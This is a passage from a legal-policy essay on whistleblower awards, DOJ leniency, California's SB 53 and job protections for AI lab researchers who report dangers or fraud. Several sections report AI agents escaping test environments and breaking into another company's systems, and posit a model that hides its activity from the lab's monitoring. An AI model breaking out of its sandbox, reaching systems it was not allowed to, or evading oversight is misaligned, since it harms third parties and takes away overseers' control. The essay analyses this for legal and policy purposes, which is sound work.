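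Only 31 of the 1,281 internal reports in the suits that Dey and colleagues read went through hotlines. Employees mostly went to their supervisor or to top management. Hotlines may resolve most of the complaints they receive, so that few reach court, but they may also work badly. Dey and colleagues cite a study by Soltes, who checked 250 companies and found obstacles to reporting at 20% of them, such as wrong phone numbers or websites that did not work. A company that wants the protection of the 120-day rule can start by calling its own hotline to check that it works.

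### Whether naming people makes them silent

The duty to name individuals could deprive prosecutors of some of the evidence they want. Employees who know that their company will give prosecutors the facts about them have reason to write less down and to refuse interviews. For a similar reason, aviation safety programs promise lenient treatment to pilots who report their own mistakes. The evidence that this happens in corporate crime cases is mostly anecdotal.

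Princeton Newport shows that a firm's records can be used against it, which gives its managers a motive to keep fewer of them, but it does not show that they did so. The two Marsh & McLennan executives refused their interviews years before the Yates memo, so people refuse even without a rule requiring companies to name culpable employees. Black, at Deutsche Bank, gave in to similar pressure and talked. Three people in two cases are too few to show how often employees refuse, or whether they refuse more often under such a rule.

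In the False Claims Act suits, 769 employees went to the authorities without first reporting internally. Of these, 72 gave fear of retaliation as their reason and about 90% gave no reason. This confirms that some people distrust their employer, but the sample excludes anyone who stayed silent out of fear, because everyone in it eventually spoke.

The rule probably changes little for people who know they are committing a crime. They risked prison before 2015 and already had good reason not to put a bribe in writing. It could matter more to people marginally involved in an offence, such as a clerk who records a false invoice on a director's orders. Her company has to name her, although she may be the witness its lawyers most need. The chance of an award or a non-prosecution agreement gives her a reason to talk to prosecutors, but not to the company's lawyers.

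Law firms that conduct internal investigations could test this by comparing how often junior employees refused interviews before and after each of the changes in 2018 and 2021. Written records would be harder to study, because apps that automatically delete messages became more common during the same years, and employees had many other reasons to use them.

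## Do the awards and the leniency rules cover an AI lab's discovery of a dangerous capability?

The Justice Department's leniency policy and whistleblower awards apply only to crimes, and finding that an AI model is dangerous is not in itself a crime. The finding alone therefore gives a lab nothing to seek leniency for and doesn't qualify a researcher for an award. For example, a tester who sends the department proof that a model can help a novice make a nerve agent has reported a serious danger but not an offence.

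Federal law requires a company that learns of a substantial hazard in a consumer product to report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and knowingly and wilfully failing to do so is a crime. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives of this crime. They had sold Gree dehumidifiers, some of which caught fire. By the autumn of 2026 Congress had imposed no similar duty on AI developers.

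The awards pilot has an exception for threats to national security that lets executives and compliance staff claim an award without waiting 120 days. But under the Department of Justice's guidance the threat must come from criminal conduct, and the tip must still fall within one of the pilot's subject areas, so the exception doesn't cover the discovery of a dangerous capability alone.

A finding becomes useful to prosecutors when it shows that someone lied or knowingly broke a law. At an AI lab, the most likely victims of a lie are investors and government customers.

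### False statements to investors

Wire fraud is the use of electronic communications, such as email, in a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to defraud and that the statements were material, meaning that they could influence the recipient's decision. Criminal securities fraud covers wilful deception in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in a private company. In January 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding its investors, although the company never sold shares to the public.

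A lab can also mislead investors with a half-truth, for example by presenting its reassuring test results and leaving out the alarming one. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), however, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company that merely fails to disclose something does not break the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that deals with misleading statements. A lab that publishes nothing about its model's hacking ability therefore usually runs less legal risk than one that publishes a false reassurance, which gives labs a reason to publish less.

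Materiality would be the hardest point to prove. Fraud cases about technology usually involve exaggeration. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed purchases that workers in fact completed by hand. A lab that hid a dangerous capability would be understating what its product could do, and its lawyers could argue that investors would have paid more for a model that could break into networks. Prosecutors could reply that the danger might delay the model's release, add security costs and expose the lab to lawsuits, so investors relying on the lab's sales forecast would want to know about it. Prosecutors would not have to show that investors lost money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a wire fraud conviction without proof that the defendants had meant to cause their victim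 an economic loss.

The SEC can bring a case by proving less than prosecutors must. Some of its civil charges over the sale of securities require only negligence, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). A lab that carelessly left an outdated safety claim in its investor materials might owe the SEC a penalty without having committed a crime. If the penalty was large enough, the SEC would owe a share to the researcher who reported the claim. The Department of Justice's awards pilot would pay her nothing, because general investor fraud is not among the eight areas it covers. Under the 2024 rules, the pilot's health care area included fraud on investors in that industry, so fraud by a lab raising money for a medical product might qualify.

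### False statements to a government customer

Knowingly and wilfully making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime even if no money changes hands. A lab with no government contract could commit this crime if it let government scientists test a model before release and gave them a doctored account of its own results. But the lie would probably not lead to a forfeiture, so there would be no award under the pilot.

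If the government is a customer, submitting a bill the lab knows to be false is a separate crime. The civil False Claims Act reaches further because it also covers people who deliberately avoid the truth or recklessly disregard it. Suppose a contract requires the lab to certify that its model has passed certain safety tests, and a manager signs the certification without reading a report showing that the model failed them. Prosecutors might struggle to prove a crime, but the government could still sue. It would have to show that the certification mattered to its decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this a demanding standard in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), and said that if an agency knows about a violation and pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter to its decision.

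A researcher who reports such a fraud can bring a *qui tam* suit, and she may now also qualify for the awards pilot, which covers fraud against the United States. The pilot used to exclude anyone whom another programme could have paid, which would have ruled her out. According to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program’s Bar on “Other Program” Claimants*, the department narrowed this exclusion on 30 July 2026 to people who actually receive another award for the same or substantially the same misconduct. It may still reduce or refuse an award to someone who might receive one elsewhere.

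The Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP) of October 2026 may also apply. A&O Shearman includes the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, among the agencies whose programmes WHIP protects. The lists in Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions* (2026) and in National Law Review omit it, but the Justice Department's page refers to seven departments, which matches A&O Shearman's count. It's harder to tell whether a contract to supply the Pentagon with an AI model counts as one of the "programs or benefits" that WHIP covers.

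### Break-ins by a lab's own agents

Some AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have left their test environments and entered other organisations' computers. According to Monroy (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. A person who did this deliberately would probably be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

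The act punishes a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, or who knowingly sends a program or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Lab staff who believe their agents are confined to a sealed test environment intend neither. *Respondeat superior* makes a company answerable for the intent of its employees and others who act on its behalf, but an AI system isn't a person in law. To convict the lab, prosecutors would therefore need to find a human with the required state of mind.

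In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had expected and disabled computers across the early internet. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage. By this reasoning, engineers who sent an agent into a network without permission could not defend themselves by saying that it had done more harm than they expected. The ruling might not cover engineers whose agent escapes from a test, because unlike Morris they do not mean it to enter other people's machines.

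An engineer who sees that an agent has entered a stranger's server, and lets it continue because the results are interesting, comes much closer to intending the access than one who doesn't know about it. A lab that had watched agents escape through the same flaw three times would also find it harder to claim ignorance on the fourth. Carelessness about a likely escape still isn't intent. But courts treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, which might apply to a manager who ordered his staff not to check the logs.

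Hiding the break-in could be a crime even if the break-in itself was not. In October 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and concealing a felony. He had hidden from the agency that outside hackers stole customer data in 2016. With an escaped AI agent there might be no underlying felony to conceal, but misleading an agency that was already investigating the lab's security could still be obstruction.

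None of the three award programmes pays for tips about hacking alone. A researcher might qualify for an SEC award if the lab had also misled investors about the incident.

### Export controls and sanctions

Exporting controlled technology without the necessary licence is a crime only if the exporter acts wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Sending a file abroad can be an export, and so can showing controlled technical information to a foreign citizen in the United States.

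A dangerous-capability finding could help to prove knowledge. If tests show that a model gives detailed help with missile guidance, and the lab keeps selling access in countries for which such information would need an export licence, managers who read the test report could no longer claim not to know what customers might obtain. They could still argue that a general-purpose model is not itself missile technology, or that its answers repeat published material, which the export rules largely exempt. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers that a model learns in training), but it said that May that it would rescind the rule. The law is unsettled on how far the remaining controls apply to a model that can produce restricted information.

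Sanctions cases are simpler because they depend mostly on who the customer is. A lab that knowingly sells a service to a sanctioned company generally breaks the law even if the model is harmless. A test showing that the model could attack power stations would make the sale look worse, but prosecutors would not need it to prove the violation.

The awards pilot covers corporate violations related to sanctions. Its published list does not name export controls, so a tip about a licensing breach would probably need a connection to sanctions, terrorism or another listed area to qualify. The Treasury's FinCEN also pays for tips about sanctions. The 2022 law that extended its programme to sanctions isn't limited to financial institutions, although Mondaq describes the programme as directed at them.

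### Who would pay and what leniency would cover

The table shows whether each of these cases falls within each programme's published scope, assuming the tip meets the programme's other conditions, such as the minimum recovery.

| What the evidence shows | Awards pilot | WHIP (October 2026) | SEC programme | Corporate Enforcement Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous, and nothing more | No | No | No | Nothing to forgive |
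| The lab deceived investors | No, except perhaps in health care | No, except perhaps in health care | Yes | Yes, for criminal charges only |
| The lab deceived a government customer | Yes | Perhaps, if a listed agency was the victim | Only if investors were also misled | Yes, for criminal charges only |
| Staff knowingly let agents break into a computer | No | No | Only if investors were also misled | Yes |
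| The lab breached sanctions | Yes | No | Only if investors were also misled | Yes |
| The lab breached export controls | Doubtful | No | Only if investors were also misled | Yes |
| The lab broke California's SB 53 | No | No | Only if investors were also misled | No, because the breach is not a federal crime |

The last column has so many "yes" entries because the policy covers every federal corporate crime except antitrust offences. The policy doesn't protect against civil cases. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) notes that it doesn't apply to the department's Civil Division or to the SEC, so a lab could receive a declination and still face a False Claims Act suit over the same certification.

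### What California requires labs to report

The duty to report AI dangers comes mainly from California law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report every critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute defines such an incident as one of four events:

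- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
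- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A high score in a hacking test is none of these events, because the first three require actual harm and the fourth requires deception outside a test of that behaviour. The state may still learn of the finding, because large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The usual interval is three months, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

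When an incident does occur, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours and must report to an appropriate authority. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, this can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Mondaq notes that the law does not define "discover". If an engineer saw a strange log entry on Monday and the safety team needed until Friday to establish that the model had disabled its monitoring on purpose, a cautious lawyer would count the 15 days from Monday.

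SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. For large developers, according to the law firm ZwillGen, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own published safety framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

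### Whether a report to California spoils credit in Washington

The Justice Department rewards a company's disclosure only if the company had no existing duty to make it, and a lab that reports an incident under SB 53 is doing what the law requires. If the Department applied that condition to SB 53 reports, the labs with the strictest legal duties would have the least chance of leniency.

The wording of the federal policy mostly prevents a state reporting duty from making a lab's self-disclosure involuntary. Only a prior duty to tell the Justice Department itself counts, as Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* (2026) confirms, and SB 53 creates a duty to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 also requires a lab to report an incident, not to admit wrongdoing. A lab can tell California that a model disabled its monitoring without saying that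 the finance director had lied to investors about the model, so its later report of the lie would still be voluntary.

The policy also makes an exception for legally required steps, so a lab with 15 days to report to California could meet that deadline even if prosecutors would prefer it to wait, as long as it told them in advance.

There are three serious arguments on the other side. One arises from the 24-hour rule, because the authority that the lab contacts may be the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department. Prosecutors could then argue that the lab had a duty to tell the department. The lab has a good answer, since SB 53 lets it choose an authority, which need not be federal. But a lab in a hurry might call the FBI, describe only the danger, and leave prosecutors to discover the related fraud themselves.

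A report to California may also ruin a lab's chance of leniency, which depends on confessing before prosecutors find out. The state's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government. Sidley's copy of the bill shows that California exempts the reports from its public records law, but that does not keep them from federal investigators. If a report contains enough to reveal a crime, prosecutors might learn of it before the lab confesses, or decide that their discovery of it was imminent.

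Finally, a report to the state does not replace one to the Justice Department, although prosecutors may make an exception for good faith. But in *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity*, McCullough, Moss and Moore (2026) expect no voluntary disclosure credit for companies that ignore signs of a crime and make a limited disclosure to a regulator. That would include a lab that had evidence of fraud and described it to California as a software problem.

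The better reading is that a lab does not forfeit leniency by complying with SB 53, but that the state deadline shortens the time it has to seek leniency. A lab that suspects a related crime should write to the Justice Department no later than the day it writes to California, even if it knows little. An October 2026 arrangement lets one disclosure of health care fraud serve two federal agencies, but California has no equivalent, so the lab has to make separate disclosures to the state and the Justice Department.

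An existing federal duty to report would do more damage to a lab's chance of leniency. Criminal settlements often require a company to report new offences to the Justice Department. A lab bound by such a settlement would be obliged to tell prosecutors, so its report would earn no declination as a voluntary disclosure. Ordinary federal procurement contracts can also require suppliers to report credible evidence of fraud to the purchasing agency's inspector general. The argument about California's wording would apply to that duty too, because it is not owed to the Justice Department.

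### An invented case

Suppose a large Californian lab has published a safety statement that its newest model "cannot attack well-defended networks without human help". The lab is raising $5 billion by selling shares, and its investor materials repeat the statement. The sale closes on day 30.

On day 0 a tester finds that the model took over a simulated company network, unaided, in six of ten attempts. The lab's danger threshold is two. Nobody has committed a crime at this point, because the people who wrote the lab's public statement believed it. The lab has no critical safety incident to report either, since the model deceived nobody and the network was a simulation. It should include the result in its next risk summary to California if the result changes its assessment of the danger from internal use. It also needs to correct the public statement, because it can't keep claiming good faith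 once it has the result.

If the lab corrects the statement on day 5 and sends investors the new version, the matter probably ends there for prosecutors. The lab has no offence to report or culprit to name, and the tester cannot claim an award, even though her work may have saved investors from a bad decision.

Now suppose the chief executive decides on day 8 to leave the statement unchanged until the money arrives. The finance director, who knows about the test, sends the materials to investors on day 10. An assistant who does not know about the test uploads the files. On day 12 the tester complains to the lab's lawyers that investors are being misled, and nothing happens. On day 30 the investors pay. Prosecutors now have evidence of wire and securities fraud, although whether the hacking result was material is still open to argument.

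On day 20 the model had also hidden some of its activity from the lab's monitoring while doing ordinary programming work. If this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the lab would have to tell California by day 35, five days after the investors had paid. An honest report would probably include the fact that the lab already knew about the model's hacking ability, which would give state officials much of the evidence of the fraud. A lab that hoped for a declination would need to approach the Justice Department by then.

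It would be risky for the lab to assume that it has until day 132, which is 120 days after the tester's complaint, to confess. The 120-day exception is tied to the awards pilot, which doesn't pay for ordinary investor fraud, and the tester's obvious route is the SEC. If the SEC opened an inquiry on day 50 and the lab confessed on day 60, the lab would have trouble showing that no government investigation was imminent when it confessed, and nothing in the exception clearly protects it.

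If the lab reports in time, it has to identify everyone involved, whatever their rank. The table shows how this would affect each person.

| Person | Could the person be paid? | How the lab would describe the person to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Yes, by the SEC | As a source of the facts, with no part in the fraud |
| Head of safety, who passed on the result | Perhaps, by the SEC, though an officer may have to wait 120 days | As a witness, or as a participant if she agreed to the delay |
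| Assistant, who uploaded the files | Only if she later brings the SEC new information | As involved, but apparently unaware |
| Finance director | Perhaps, by the SEC, unless convicted, and probably at a reduced rate | As a culpable individual |
| Chief executive | Perhaps, on the same terms | As a culpable individual |

If the SEC collected $60 million, it would owe an eligible tester between $6 million and $18 million. The SEC limits when compliance and internal audit staff can receive awards, as the Justice Department's pilot does. A tester would not ordinarily count as such staff, because measuring what a model can do is technical work, but an employee whose main task was to check whether the lab was obeying SB 53 and its own safety framework might. Even then, she could claim without waiting if she reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to prevent substantial financial harm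 to investors. With $5 billion due in 18 days, she would have a strong argument that it was.

The chief executive's involvement would not automatically disqualify the lab from a declination. Davis Polk notes that the 2026 policy does not list senior executives' participation as an aggravating circumstance. Prosecutors could still point to the seriousness of a fraud on this scale. Even with a declination, the lab would have to surrender its gains, and the two sides could disagree widely about how large those were. If the truth would have lowered the share price by 4%, the lab's lawyers might put the gain at $200 million, while prosecutors might start from the whole $5 billion. California's maximum penalty for the false safety statement would be $1 million if it counted as a single violation.

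## What can an AI researcher gain or lose by reporting outside the company?

A researcher who tells the SEC about fraud at her AI lab can win an award and, if the lab punishes her, sue for twice her lost pay. If she reports only that a model is dangerous, no federal programme pays her. In that case, whether the law protects her job depends on where she works, her duties and whom she tells. She may also have signed a contract that limits what she can say, and much of her wealth may be in the lab's shares.

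### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. By refusing, he risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published the terms that May. Departing staff had to sign a release containing the promise, and the agreement was confidential, so a former employee could not explain why she was silent. Other company documents allowed OpenAI to cancel a former employee's equity or bar her from the occasional sales where staff could turn it into cash. OpenAI was private, so she could not sell her equity on a stock market.

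Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI dropped the promise from its exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

On 4 June 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported on a letter from 13 current and former staff of the two labs. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and a promise that labs would not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

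In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their letter relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC had used against KBR in 2015. The rule bars anyone from impeding reports to the SEC of possible securities law violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to the letter, OpenAI's agreements had no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

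The SEC can act against private companies, including OpenAI, over exit agreements that make staff waive whistleblower awards. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid the SEC $225,000 over such agreements. The SEC can act even if no fraud has occurred and the company has never enforced the waiver.

Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It doesn't stop a lab from forbidding a former employee to tell a journalist about a dangerous model. A 2016 federal trade secrets law protects a worker who gives a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But a researcher who sends an official a test result showing a danger but no violation can't be sure that the law covers her.

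### Which laws protect her job

No single federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. An AI researcher has to rely on several laws written for different purposes.

| Law | Workers covered | What they must report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Staff of listed companies and their subsidiaries | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | Job back, back pay with interest, costs | None |
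| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Staff of any company | A breach of securities law | The SEC | Job back, double back pay, costs | 10% to 30% of the money collected |
| California's SB 53 | Staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people at the lab | Court order, legal fees | None |
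| New York Labor Law | Current and former staff and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | None |
| EU whistleblower directive | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, an authority or, in some cases, the public | Depends on the country | None |

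Sarbanes-Oxley protects whistleblowers at Google DeepMind and Meta because Alphabet and Meta are listed companies, but American courts have generally refused to apply it to staff who work abroad, such as DeepMind's in London. Anthropic's staff probably gained this protection only when the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI was still private then and is reportedly considering a listing in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

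An OpenAI researcher who believes that the company is deceiving its investors has to rely on Dodd-Frank, which protects her only if she tells the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, complained to senior management about suspected securities violations. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. At a private company, an employee who follows the usual advice and tells her manager first may have no federal protection until she reports to the SEC.

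SB 53 is the only law in the table written for AI developers. It covers safety testers, but not an engineer on another team who sees an alarming log. An earlier draft also protected contractors and unpaid advisers. In the radio interview *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026), critics argue that lobbying left the law too weak to protect whistleblowers effectively. Sayidali and colleagues object that the law protects a warning of danger only if the risk is catastrophic.

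These criticisms are fair for dangers that break no law, but they matter less for violations, because an older California statute protects any employee who reports a breach of state or federal law to the authorities or to her managers. If a lab publishes a false safety statement in breach of SB 53, that statute protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports it.

New York's labour law protects a worker who reports conduct by her employer that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. She must normally try to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. From 1 January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents. The Act leaves worker protection to the labour law, but its new duties create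 more possible violations for workers to report.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a lab that ignores a dangerous-capability finding may be breaking the law. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities haven't acted within the time allowed or the public faces imminent danger. A researcher in Dublin or Paris can use these protections against her employer. A researcher in San Francisco can send a tip to the EU's AI Office, but she would find it hard to enforce European employment protection against an American company.

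### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators proposed a federal law for AI workers, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 15 May 2025. The bill, S. 1792, went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Its main sponsor is Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the judiciary committee.

The U.S. Senate bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting one of two things:

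- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire one of the most advanced systems. A researcher could report, for instance, that departing staff keep their access to a model's weights.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

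Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, value the second half of that definition most, because many serious AI risks are not illegal. They point out that federal employees have been covered by a similar standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to be looming before a worker may speak.

The bill's wording protects a report of a danger only if there was also a failure to respond to it. Suppose a tester finds that a model can take over a company network, and her manager fires her the next morning for writing it down. The lab had barely had time to respond, so the bill may not protect her. She could argue that firing her was itself an inappropriate response, but she wrote the report before she was fired. Congress could close this gap by protecting reports of the danger itself.

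The worker may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or independent safety organisations. If the employer retaliates, she can complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days, she can take the case to a federal court, with a jury. The remedies include her old job with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer can't force her into private arbitration first.

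The bill gives workers up to six years to sue, which Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) compares favourably with the three years it says federal employees generally have. But a worker must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill adopts the department's procedure for airline whistleblowers, who have 90 days to do so. A researcher who relied on the six-year limit and missed the 90-day deadline could lose her case.

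If she complains in time, she has to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

S. 1792 offers no award, as Legal 500 points out.

In late September 2026 Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill, S. 1792, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and on 5 November the bill was still pending. In June, he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still arguing about what to include in the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the amendment fails, S. 1792 will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January,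 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

A different federal bill could remove some of the existing protection. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It included whistleblower protections, but it would also override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If that included SB 53's employment provisions, Californian researchers would depend on whatever Congress enacted in their place. By November Trahan was reworking the safety part of the package so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues.

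### New York's appeal to AI workers

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who work on AI to tell her office about dangerous or illegal conduct by their companies (Gurrieri 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Workers can complain confidentially through a secure online portal.

James's alert sought "information about dangerous and potentially illegal activity", according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), so her request was not limited to crimes. Her powers are narrower than her request. According to Mondaq, her office cited her general civil authority, the RAISE Act and a state data security law, as well as the federal hacking statute, under which she can seek civil remedies. If a tip shows that a model can design a pathogen, but the lab has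 stored its data securely and broken no other law, she may have no case to bring, at least until the RAISE Act takes effect. She could still warn other officials. None of the laws she cited gives the informant a share of a penalty.

On 17 November New York Attorney General James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. Crowell & Moring expects it to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act (*New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). If it does, a researcher who tells the unit that her lab has hidden a safety incident will be reporting the breach to the people responsible for punishing it.

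A researcher's protection still depends on where she works. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have staff in New York City, and the state's labour law protects them. A tester in San Francisco who answered James's appeal probably could not rely on that law, and SB 53's list of recipients does not include other states' attorneys general. If she has found a danger but no violation, she would be safer sending her report to California's attorney general.

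### The labs' own channels

All these laws except Dodd-Frank can protect a researcher who reports internally, and most researchers have a channel for doing so. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Anthropic has promised staff in its safety policy that they can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that no non-disparagement clause will stop them from raising safety concerns in public. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to run an anonymous channel for covered employees, give the person who reported monthly updates, and tell its directors about the reports every quarter.

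A hotline is no use to a researcher who fears losing her job for raising concerns. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company blamed the way he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that humans were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents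 think.

OpenAI denied this. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Neither side published evidence that would let an outsider decide. But the three dismissed employees, or former colleagues in a similar position, would face legal difficulties. OpenAI was not listed, so Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply, and Dodd-Frank would protect them only if they had reported to the SEC. SB 53 might cover warnings they gave their managers, but neither it nor S. 1792 would have protected their conversations with METR, which is not a government authority. For internal warnings, S. 1792 would have made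 OpenAI prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, and SB 53 has a similar rule for covered employees. A company can withhold its reasons from the press, but it would have to give them in a trial under either rule.

Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier dispute from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such cases deter other staff because almost nobody can prove retaliation. That may well be true, although a company that had dismissed someone for a good reason would also find it hard to prove its motive.

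### What she stands to lose in money

The value of a researcher's shares can far exceed her salary. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its public offering, which Khaleej Times expected to create thousands of paper millionaires. Most existing holders can't sell freely for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

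Suppose a tester will receive 40,000 shares only if she stays at the company. At $83 a share, they are worth about $3.3 million. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will lose her job for reporting, and no law protects her, her expected loss is about $1 million. If she would have a 50% chance of recovering the shares through a retaliation claim, her expected loss falls to about $500,000.

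An award for reporting fraud could make up for this. In the invented case of the lab that hid a hacking result from investors, the SEC would owe the tester between $6 million and $18 million. If that outcome has a 5% chance, her expected award is between $300,000 and $900,000, which is roughly what she risks. If she has found a danger but no fraud, she would get no award and is less likely to have legal protection, so she faces the full $1 million loss.

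The shares she already owns also discourage her from speaking. If her warning becomes public and the price falls, she loses money. She can't legally sell first, because that would be trading on important information the public doesn't have. The figures in this example are invented, and a researcher worried about mass deaths may not consider her shares at all. But Kokotajlo's decision was newsworthy partly because few people expected anyone to risk that much money for the right to speak.

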